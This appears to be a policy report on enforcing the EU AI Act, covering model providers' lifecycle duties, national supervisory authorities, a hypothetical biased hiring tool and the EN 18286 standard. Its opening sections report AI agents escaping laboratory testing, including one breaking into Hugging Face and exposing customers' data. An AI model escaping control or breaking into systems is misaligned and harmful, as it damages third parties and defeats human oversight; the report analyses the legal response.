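But under Article 55, the systemic risks that providers must assess and reduce include those arising from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Including "development" would have little purpose if nothing before release counted. Recital 114, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls for measures "along the entire model's lifecycle" and for providers to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers start the lifecycle at the large pre-training run, in which a model learns from most of its data. A provider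 also has two weeks to inform the Commission once it learns that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations, which can be months before anyone can buy the model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises an argument that an analyst named Farrell based on the same lifecycle duty before the July incidents. Farrell concluded that the AI Office had a legal basis to seek some oversight of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, if Anthropic planned to deploy it in the EU. Under this argument, the duty before release depends on a planned release.

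The exemption and the lifecycle duty can both apply. A car maker may crash prototypes freely, but must take account of what the crashes revealed when it puts the car on sale. Similarly, the exemption would prevent the Office from intervening while a test is under way. Once the company sells the model in the EU, it would have to show that it had assessed the risks that appeared during development, and an escape would be important evidence.

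A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act while a model is being tested, but that the act becomes enforceable if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The official gave the Hugging Face incident as an example, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU.

The comparison makes sense as policy, because a break-in does victims just as much harm if the attacking model is unreleased, but the act's text gives it less support. The act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The act's exception for tests in real-world conditions also does little to help the Commission, because it concerns temporary tests that a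 company plans in order to try out an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape is an accident.

Recital 97 offers the Commission better support. Under it, the duties for models should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and "the rights of natural persons are not affected". An agent that breaks into a platform and exposes its customers' personal data could take the company outside that exception. However, a recital only helps judges interpret an article and cannot override a clear one. Recital 97 also concerns internal use, so it applies more clearly to a model that a laboratory's staff already rely on in their work than to one still being tested.

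The Commission would have a stronger case if it concentrated on how the companies manage risk and used the escapes as evidence. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies sell models in the EU and have duties for those models. If an escaped model was a later version of one already on sale, the Commission's guidelines would usually treat the two as the same model, so the company could not call it unreleased. If the model went on sale after the escape, the company had to take the escape into account before releasing it. The Office's question about changes to risk assessment and security fits such a case.

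This approach cannot cover a model that a company never sells in the EU and that shares no pre-training run with one it does sell there. A laboratory could keep such a model for its own researchers and have no duties under the model rules, no matter how much damage the model did if it escaped. The injured companies would have to rely on criminal law and their own claims for damages.

The July incidents also pose a timing problem because they fell within the grace period, before the Commission could impose fines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offence was committed, and a provider could use that rule to challenge a fine for conduct in July. The Commission could avoid the problem by basing a fine on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected. It could also fine a provider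 for a misleading answer given in the autumn.

No court has ruled on any of this. A formal decision against either company would probably lead to the first judgment, and a provider that expects to win on the exemption has good reason to sue.

### Whether the EU needs new rules

The European Commission maintains that the existing rules are adequate. When it announced the start of enforcement, it listed "AI acting outside human control" among the risks they address. Virkkunen later called the act a strong basis for dealing with the problems that AI agents pose, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. This fairly describes the subjects the act covers, but the dispute with Scannell is about when its duties begin.

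Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, blames the Commission more than the law. He said its working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology, and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He was speaking in the weeks after the first requests went out, so he knew the Office had started work but still found it too slow.

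Voss also said the Commission had neglected liability, which decides who pays for damage. Other members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the act. Stronger enforcement would not answer this criticism, because a fine of 3% of turnover may deter OpenAI but would not pay for Hugging Face's repairs.

According to the same issue of Uuk's newsletter, The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up regulation and were weighing the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of acting if other countries did not follow. The newspaper described the Hugging Face break-in as a "murky area" for enforcement because of the exemption for testing. New legislation could remove the uncertainty, but even the AI Omnibus, whose main purpose was to give companies more time, took eight months from proposal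 to publication.

An amendment that brought testing within the act would also have drawbacks. Laboratories find dangerous behaviour by provoking it, so if every failed test counted as a breach, they would have a reason to test less. A narrower amendment could leave experiments alone and require companies to contain the models they test and report every escape. Such a rule would also cover models that are never sold, at least if their developers had some other connection with the EU.

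Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, offers limited help. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act, which obliges its provider to assess risks from the service's design and use. But the Act does not regulate how companies build or train models, as Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface points out in an analysis that Uuk summarises. It could apply if ChatGPT itself harmed its users, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory is not part of that service. Böswald recommends that the Commission's teams for the two laws connect their risk assessments, so that each team learns what the other finds out about OpenAI.

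In November, three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's heads of government calling for full use of existing powers. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their proposal needs staff who can carry out those steps, but no new law.

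### Staff and technical capacity

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. She said that most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is the expertise needed to deal with a break-in by an AI agent.

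The technology news site The Next Web put the unit at 36 people in late July, days before the new powers took effect, and the New York Times counted about 40 in September. The difference is small and may only reflect who counts as a member, so the figures don't show that the unit grew over the summer, when it began to enforce the rules.

The unit's work grew, but it has only forty people, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. They also have to hold technical dialogues, prepare evaluations and assess the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Omnibus also gave the Office many AI systems to supervise, so the unit cannot count on borrowing staff from other teams. The New York Times found that shortages of staff and money had already hampered enforcement, and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs.

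Outsiders can take on part of the unit's work. Anthropic has offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The Scientific Panel, which helped with the questions about containment, has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Even when independent experts carry out an evaluation, officials still have to decide what to test, judge the results and defend the decision in court.

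Checking what companies report may be harder than finding people to read it. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, such as how much computing power they have used and the results of their evaluations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations.

The same problem arises with the number of escapes. For the Hugging Face break-in, the Office can compare OpenAI's answers with the platform's records and with an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. If a model escaped and no outsider noticed, the Office depends on the company's logs and on employees willing to use the whistleblower tool.

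## How national authorities supervise AI systems

National authorities supervise most AI systems in the EU, including the recruitment and exam-scoring software that employers and schools buy from specialist firms. The requirements for these high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, national authorities mainly enforce the banned practices and the transparency duties.

### What each member state must set up

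Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products. One body can do both jobs. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the country's single point of contact.

The authorities must act independently and impartially. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces also requires them to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, but the act sets no minimum number. Every two years, each government must tell the Commission whether its authorities have adequate money and staff. Article 70 does not require these reports to be published, which makes it hard to compare countries.

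Article 74 assigns some AI supervision to particular authorities, so a government cannot simply give all of it to one regulator. The authority that regulates medical devices also supervises the AI in them, and financial supervisors are responsible for AI in lending. Governments may choose another body in both cases if they ensure coordination. Data protection authorities or equally independent bodies must supervise AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections. Countries therefore differ mainly in which authority supervises the remaining systems and which coordinates the others.

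### Four national designs

| Country | Main body | Legal basis | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA, a dedicated AI agency | Royal Decree 729/2023 | AESIA supervises by default; sector regulators keep some areas |
| Ireland | AI Office of Ireland, as coordinator | Designations of 2025; outline bill of February 2026 | Fifteen existing authorities supervise their own fields |
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator | KI-MIG, in force since 29 July 2026 | Central authority alongside sector and state authorities |
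| Italy | ACN for cybersecurity and AgID for digital government | Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025 | ACN inspects and fines; AgID is the notifying authority |

Spain approved the statute of its AI agency, AESIA, in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Under a draft law the government approved in March 2025, AESIA would supervise hiring software and the Bank of Spain would supervise credit scoring. A dedicated agency can bring together engineers and lawyers who work only on AI. But it has to learn about each industry from scratch, and AESIA belongs to the same ministry that promotes AI in Spain.

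Ireland divides the supervision of AI systems among existing authorities. By September 2025 it had designated fifteen, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. The outline bill would add a central office to coordinate them and give them access to technical experts. An employment body already knows how to recognise discrimination in hiring, so it may need only a few specialists to examine the software. The design works less well for a product used in many sectors, because each authority can reasonably expect another to take the case.

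Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, a large regulator that already oversees electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. It is now the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office for the AI Act, as it announced on the day the law took effect (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Germany missed the EU deadline for naming authorities by almost a year.

Other German bodies keep much of the supervisory work. According to a government speech published by the Bundesregierung, the authorities already responsible for product markets would also supervise AI in those markets, with support from a new coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a summary of the February draft by the industry association KI Bundesverband, reports that the financial regulator BaFin keeps responsibility for AI in finance, and that authorities in the 16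 federal states keep responsibility for AI in education and social services.

Germany's federal states are the most likely source of inconsistency. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, a statement by the digital industry association, warns of a patchwork if the states do not work together, for example on AI used by their own public offices. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed a resolution alongside the law calling for efficient and uniform market surveillance, but the resolution cannot ensure that 16 authorities interpret a requirement the same way.

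Italy assigned AI supervision to two existing agencies. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) handles inspections and fines, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority. The central bank and the securities and insurance regulators supervise AI in their sectors. ACN's technical experience should help it more in investigating a hacked system than a biased one. ACN also answers to the prime minister's office, which creates a potential conflict of interest when it supervises a ministry's use of AI.

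Nobody can yet say which design works best, since none of these bodies has had to enforce the high-risk requirements. For now, companies may hear more from data protection authorities. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article from a German consultancy, argues that these authorities usually matter more to firms using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. That is plausible for hiring software, which processes personal data and so already had to comply with data protection law.

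### How many countries are ready

The European Parliament's count of eight contact points notified by March 2026 is a poor measure of readiness. A country may have passed its law but not yet notified the Commission, or it may have notified a contact point with hardly any staff.

Germany's law closed a large gap in supervision in July, but Denmark still had one in August. Four days after the transparency duties began, B.T.'s newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) found that Denmark had not named a national supervisor and had no channel for complaints. Denmark had already passed a law in May 2025 that gave three authorities powers over banned practices, so the gap probably concerned the newer duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

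In November, member states were still comparing experiences of appointing market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. He argues that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules.

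The act binds companies even where no authority exists. But without an authority, a person who has been wronged can complain only to a court, and nobody inspects the product.

### A suspicious hiring tool, from complaint to evidence

Suppose a Spanish software firm builds a tool on a GPT model to rank job applicants and sells it to a bank in Frankfurt. In early 2028, a rejected applicant suspects that the tool marks down women who have taken career breaks. The firm first sold this version after 2 December 2027, so it is not exempt from the high-risk rules, as an older, unchanged version would be.

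Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the bank to explain what part the tool played in its decision. Under Article 85, she can also complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take her complaint into account but does not have to open a case.

In Germany, a complaint about AI that a bank uses to recruit staff goes to the Bundesnetzagentur, because financial supervisors are responsible only for AI directly connected with financial services. This applies even if the software firm is Spanish, because the AI Act follows product law, under which each authority polices its own market. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the authority in a company's home country usually leads the investigation.

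Article 74 gives the authority full access to the firm's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the tool, as far as its task requires. Officials could check whether the training data came from past hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. They could also test the tool themselves. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities acquire products under a cover identity, and Article 74 lets them do so remotely. An official could open a customer account and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break.

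The firm must hand over source code only if the authority needs it to assess conformity and has exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. This restriction may not hinder the authority much, because the code of a tool that learned from data often reveals less about bias than the data and the scores do. Code matters more if a programmer wrote the scoring rules by hand, such as one that deducts points for gaps in employment.

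The cause might also lie in the GPT model, whose inner workings the Spanish firm cannot inspect. If the authority has tried everything else, it can ask the AI Office for information about the model. The Office must reply within 30 days, but it decides which information is relevant.

Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, a role in supervision. Under the AI Omnibus, they request documents created under the act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test. This gives companies a single contact but makes the bodies dependent on how quickly the authority works. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

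### The corrective order and the dispute over it

Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate the tool against the whole act once it has sufficient reason to believe that the tool threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the tool does not comply, the authority must order the firm to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within 15 working days at most. The firm could switch off a feature in that time, but it could rarely retrain a model and prove that the bias had gone, so it would probably have to stop selling the tool while fixing it.

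The firm might argue that its tool is not high-risk. The act exempts some Annex III systems, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but a tool that scores applicants almost certainly would not, because systems that profile people are never exempt. Under Article 80, the authority examines the classification and, if it disagrees, orders the firm to meet the high-risk requirements. A firm that misclassified its product to avoid the rules can be fined even if it then complies. Providers must register exempted systems in the EU database, which helps authorities find such cases.

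Article 82 allows the authority to demand changes to a high-risk system that endangers people, even if the system meets every requirement.

If the breach extends beyond Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the firm must correct the tool everywhere in the EU. If the firm does not correct it adequately, the authority must restrict or ban the tool in Germany and notify the others again. If neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months, the restriction or ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate measures in their own markets.

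Suppose the Bundesnetzagentur notifies its ban on 1 March 2028 and AESIA objects on 20 May because it considers the tests flawed. Under Article 81, the Commission consults the German authority and the firm, and must rule by 1 September, six months after the notification. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise, Germany must lift the ban. For prohibited practices, authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days from the notification to rule.

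One capable authority can thus protect people in countries whose own authorities are weak. But a firm that turns out to be right may lose access to the German market for six months before the Commission clears it.

### National fines

Member states write their own rules on penalties, within the maximum fines set by Article 99. The AI Omnibus extended the lower maximums for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets.

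If the Spanish firm has 400 employees and a turnover of EUR 80 million, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is 3% of turnover, or EUR 2.4 million. The maximum for misleading the authority is 1%, or EUR 800,000. But the AI Omnibus did not extend the lower cap to banned practices, so the firm could be fined up to EUR 35 million, almost half its annual turnover, for selling software that reads employees' emotions at work. The authority would still have to keep the fine proportionate and consider the firm's economic viability.

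In some countries, a court rather than the authority imposes the fine. Each country also decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a ministry that uses an unlawful hiring tool may be fined in one country but not in another.

### Where national supervision ends

Under Article 75, as amended by the AI Omnibus, only the AI Office supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise a system built on its maker's own model if it relates to a regulated product or critical infrastructure, if police, border authorities or a financial institution provide it, or if it serves the administration of justice.

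The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is badly drafted. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which concerns only financial supervision. Read literally, the exception would never cover the police. It makes more sense to read the condition as limiting only the exception for financial institutions.

| System | Supervisor of the provider | Supervisor of the deployer |
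|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, used by a law firm | AI Office | National authority |
| A software firm's hiring tool built on a GPT model | National authority | National authority |
| An assistant that a very large social network develops for its own platform | AI Office | AI Office |
| A credit scorer that a bank develops for its own lending | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |

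Whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises an AI system depends largely on who made the model, and much less on what the system does. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise a Spanish firm's competing product. The two regulators may therefore interpret the same requirement differently for rival products.

Supervision of credit scoring can also be divided. If a bank bought its scoring system from the laboratory that made the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank. The exception for financial institutions covers only systems they provide themselves.

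A national authority that suspects a breach involving an AI system supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it declines. The request must go through the country's single point of contact, so authorities in a country that has not appointed one cannot make such a request.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

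The AI Office is responsible for supervising ChatGPT both because OpenAI built it on its own model and because it is a designated search engine. The designation makes this responsibility more secure, because exceptions such as those for medical devices and justice do not apply to designated platforms and search engines.

It adds a second set of duties. Under recital 32 of the AI Omnibus, examination of such a system should start with the risk assessment, safeguards and audit that the Digital Services Act requires. If ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice, the Commission's platform team would start with OpenAI's assessment of that risk and could ask the AI Office for an opinion. The Office could still investigate a breach of the AI Act, such as manipulation harmful enough to be banned.

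Both teams work for the Commission, but according to the same recital, they may use information obtained under one law to apply the other only if the company agrees. The Commission might therefore have to ask OpenAI the same question twice. This restriction limits how closely the two teams can follow Böswald's recommendation to connect their work. They should also take account of each other's fines, so that OpenAI does not pay twice for the same conduct.

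### What the AI Board can and cannot do

The AI Board is meant to keep supervision consistent across the 27 member states. Each state sends one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The AI Office prepares the agenda and attends meetings but has no vote. Market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities each have a permanent subgroup where officials can compare similar cases.

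The Board can issue opinions and recommendations, spread good practice and support joint investigations if the authorities concerned agree. It cannot order an authority to open a case, overturn a decision or make a government hire inspectors. Its counterpart in data protection, the European Data Protection Board, can settle disputes between national authorities with a binding decision. Under the AI Act the Commission settles them, but only after one authority has restricted a system.

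There is no quick remedy when a national authority does nothing. Authorities in other member states can act in their own markets, and the Commission can sue the inactive authority's member state before the Court of Justice, but that usually takes years.

On 18 November 2026 the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, under which its members will elect a chair for two years. Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the Council presidency, which rotates every six months. An elected chair will have more time to follow up with countries that are behind, but can still only use persuasion. The European Commission expects the first meeting under the new rules in early March 2027.

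### Regulatory sandboxes

Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the act originally required, and may share one with other countries. The AI Office may open its own for the systems it supervises.

The company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system over a limited period. The authority gives guidance and supervises the tests, which may involve real users. It can suspend the tests or end the company's participation if a serious risk cannot be adequately reduced. Afterwards the authority gives the company an exit report, which market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take "positively into account". The company still has to complete the conformity assessment.

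A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. The same protection applies under other laws if the authorities that enforce them took part and gave guidance. The company may still have to pay compensation, so an applicant whom a tool wrongly rejected during a trial could sue. For certain projects in the public interest, developers may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions. For example, they could use existing hospital records to train a tool that detects disease.

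Spain set up a pilot sandbox by royal decree in November 2023 and selected twelve high-risk systems for it in 2025. An authority can learn from such projects how developers test for bias in practice, which it will need to know when it inspects their systems. But its officials may later find it hard to rule against a product they helped shape.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, under Article 60. They need the market surveillance authority's approval, but if it does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The German draft that the KI Bundesverband summarised included the 30-day rule. The rule keeps an overloaded authority from delaying a start-up, but it could also let a firm test a hiring tool on real applicants before any official had read the plan. Those applicants would still have to give informed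 consent, and the firm would have to ensure that the tool's decisions could be disregarded or reversed.

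## How technical standards are commissioned, written and accepted

The AI Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to take "appropriate" measures against biases in its data, but leaves the details of testing to harmonised standards. Articles 40 and 41 of the act govern these standards, together with Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation.

The Commission decides which standards it needs, private organisations write them, and the Commission then decides whether each finished standard should have legal effect. The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management in companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The experts writing it agreed on a draft in October 2025, and it gained legal effect a year later.

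### The Commission's request

The Commission orders a standard by sending a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (which specialises in telecommunications). A committee of member-state representatives votes on the request. Under Article 40, the Commission must also consult the AI Board and interested groups, including the Advisory Forum. The Forum elected its co-chairs only in November 2026, so it will probably have more influence on later requests than on existing ones.

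CEN and CENELEC received the first AI request, which they call M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the act entered into force, and began work on the standards while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the law. The Commission issued a new request, M/613, in 2025 to match the final text. CEN and CENELEC describe M/613 as an amendment, although the Commission's decision formally repealed the earlier request.

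The European Commission lists ten subjects on which it has requested standards:

- risk management
- quality and governance of datasets
- logging
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

All ten concern high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models use codes of practice instead.

In a request, the Commission can set the subject, the articles that the standard must support and the deadline, and can require progress reports. For AI, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months and explain how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. But they may decline a request, and the standardisation regulation sets no fine for missing a deadline. If a standard is late, the Commission can press for faster work, publish guidance or, under strict conditions, write its own rules.

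### Drafting in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. The Danish standards organisation runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. The committee's five working groups deal with strategy, operational matters, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. Experts join through their national standards organisation. The trade union confederation ETUC reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.

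The committee prefers to adopt an international standard where a suitable one exists, because a company that sells worldwide can then follow one set of rules. For quality management, the obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found it unsuitable because its purpose and its idea of risk differ from the AI Act's, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's approach, a software firm could competently manage a biased hiring tool as a threat to its reputation while doing little for the applicants.

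In February 2026, seven European Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as counsellors, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They attend meetings, explain the AI Act and warn the experts about problems that could later lead to a standard being rejected, but they do not vote or draft.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials, some from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the drafts, and how the standards fitted together. The experts writing the standards have good reason to act on such comments, because the Commission will later decide whether each standard takes legal effect. Officials can therefore influence a clause without writing it, by telling the working group that it would probably fail the final review.

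National regulators can take part more directly. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by the JTC 21 secretariat to member-state officials, points out that authorities can join the national committees that follow JTC 21's work. These committees prepare each country's comments, so a market surveillance authority could propose wording for the bias tests it will later use in inspections. Commission officials are not allowed to propose wording.

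### Public enquiry and national votes

The working group on operational matters agreed unanimously on the text of the quality management standard on 14 October 2025, according to the November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A public enquiry on the draft then ran until 22 January 2026.

During an enquiry, each national standards organisation collects comments on the draft and votes on it. Anyone may comment, including companies, trade unions and members of the public. The working group normally deals with the comments and sends a final text to the national organisations for a second vote, called the Formal Vote. Large countries' votes count for more than those of small countries. The Commission cannot vote at either stage.

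CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

### What EN 18286 requires of a company

The standard supports Article 17 of the act, which requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for complying with the law. These must cover several areas, including design, testing, data management, record-keeping, serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

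EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system. It applies in any sector and covers governance, documentation and control throughout a product's life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

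To satisfy Article 17, the Spanish firm that sells its hiring tool to a bank in Frankfurt would have to decide who is responsible for compliance and write down how it selects and checks training data. It would need defined tests for each new version and records that an inspector could read years later. It would also need a procedure for responding if the bank reports that the tool ranks women with career breaks too low.

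EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it governs how a company works, and a company with excellent paperwork can still sell a biased product. CEN-CENELEC therefore overstated its effect when it wrote on publication that the standard "changes everything". An inspector could use it to establish whether the Spanish firm had a procedure for testing bias and followed it. To judge whether the test was good enough, the inspector would need the standards on data and bias, which JTC 21 has taken much longer to write.

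### The Commission's review

Before a standard can take legal effect, the Commission checks whether it meets the request and whether it gives the protection the act requires. In other fields, the Commission often relies on outside consultants for this. For AI, it decided to use its own staff, mainly from the AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre.

Reviewers use a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed for the consultants. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should be consistent with EU law but not interpret it. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

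The last criterion fits EN 18286 badly because Article 17 is about the company, so the Commission must have applied it flexibly. The ban on interpreting the law will be harder to apply to the standard on bias, because specifying which tests are sufficient requires interpreting the word "appropriate".

The Commission can accept a standard, refuse it or accept it with restrictions, for example by leaving out a weak clause. It cannot rewrite the clause, so if it wants different wording, it has to persuade JTC 21 to produce a new version, which takes more time.

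### From publication to legal effect

The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It announced the decision on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

A company that bought the standard in August could use it as a guide, but had no presumption of conformity. The Commission's decision can change anyone's legal position because it comes from a public institution that has checked the text, and the Court of Justice can review it. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and their publishing a standard does not have that effect. If it did, a private committee could decide by itself what counts as complying with an EU regulation.

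The presumption moves the burden of proof. Suppose the Bundesnetzagentur questions the Spanish firm's procedures for managing data. If the firm follows EN 18286, the authority must show that the procedures break the law, whereas if the firm designed its own procedures, the firm must show that they are adequate. Makers of some biometric systems can also do without an outside certifier if they follow published standards.

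An annex to each standard matches the standard's clauses to articles of the act, and the presumption of conformity covers only those articles. For example, a company cannot use EN 18286 to prove that its product is accurate. The presumption will be of little use before 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply.

It is also unclear whether a standard for Article 17 can create a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which would exclude Article 17. The Commission evidently takes a broader view. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17, rejected that standard, and then published the reference to EN 18286. An authority challenging a company's procedures might still argue for the narrower reading in court.

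A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, even after its reference has been published, if it believes the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. An objection cannot change the text of the standard.

### Why the standards are late

The first request set CEN and CENELEC a deadline of April 2025. The second moved it to August 2026, the month in which most high-risk rules were then due to apply. Even if the standards had arrived on time, companies would have had no time to read them, change their products and prepare for checks. The secretariat expected to deliver only the first standards in the second half of 2026.

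The JTC 21 secretariat attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who were new to writing standards. The last two reasons are partly a result of CEN and CENELEC inviting a wider range of people than usual, who needed time to learn the procedures and agree.

Progress was uneven when ETUC described the drafts in November 2025:

| Subject | State of the draft in November 2025 |
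|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry |
| Risk management | Working group resolving objections to the section on the risk management process |
| Cybersecurity | With the Commission for a preview before enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | New scope agreed; drafting under way |
| Accuracy and robustness | New scope agreed; drafting under way |
| Datasets | Working draft tentatively due in December |
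| Bias | Working draft tentatively due in December |

The two subjects at the bottom of the table matter most to a rejected job applicant. They were also the furthest from completion.

A 2026 information sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in preparation. The first number overstates the committee's progress, because several of the 18 are technical reports and one of the standards covers the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the ten requested subjects. The sheet lists EN 18286 as published, but the risk management standard and the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development.

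EN 18286 took exactly one year from agreement in the working group to publication in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft that the working group agrees on after 2 December 2026 would gain legal effect only after the rules for hiring, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses start to apply. JTC 21 may move faster now that it has been through the process once, but companies also need time to put a standard into practice.

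The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards as one reason for the AI Omnibus. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules begin once it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on a final date if they were not. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. This lets companies plan ahead, but the rules will begin in December 2027 whether or not JTC 21 has finished.

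### The exceptional measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards, which manage the standards programme, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the working groups have dealt with the comments on the requested standards.

Two weeks later, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. The boards also decided that a standard could skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter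 of 2026.

ETUC reports that some members of the working groups had concerns about these decisions, and that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of those concerns. Experts might object because someone who had spent two years negotiating a text could find that a few colleagues had finished it. That person could still comment, but with much less influence than in a group that works by consensus.

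Skipping the Formal Vote can also leave known flaws in a published standard, because CEN and CENELEC said they would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. For example, a disability organisation might point out during the enquiry that the bias tests don't account for applicants who use screen readers. If the enquiry vote is positive and the committee skips the Formal Vote, the flawed tests go into the published standard. The Commission could still refuse or restrict the reference, but only if its reviewers took the same comment seriously.

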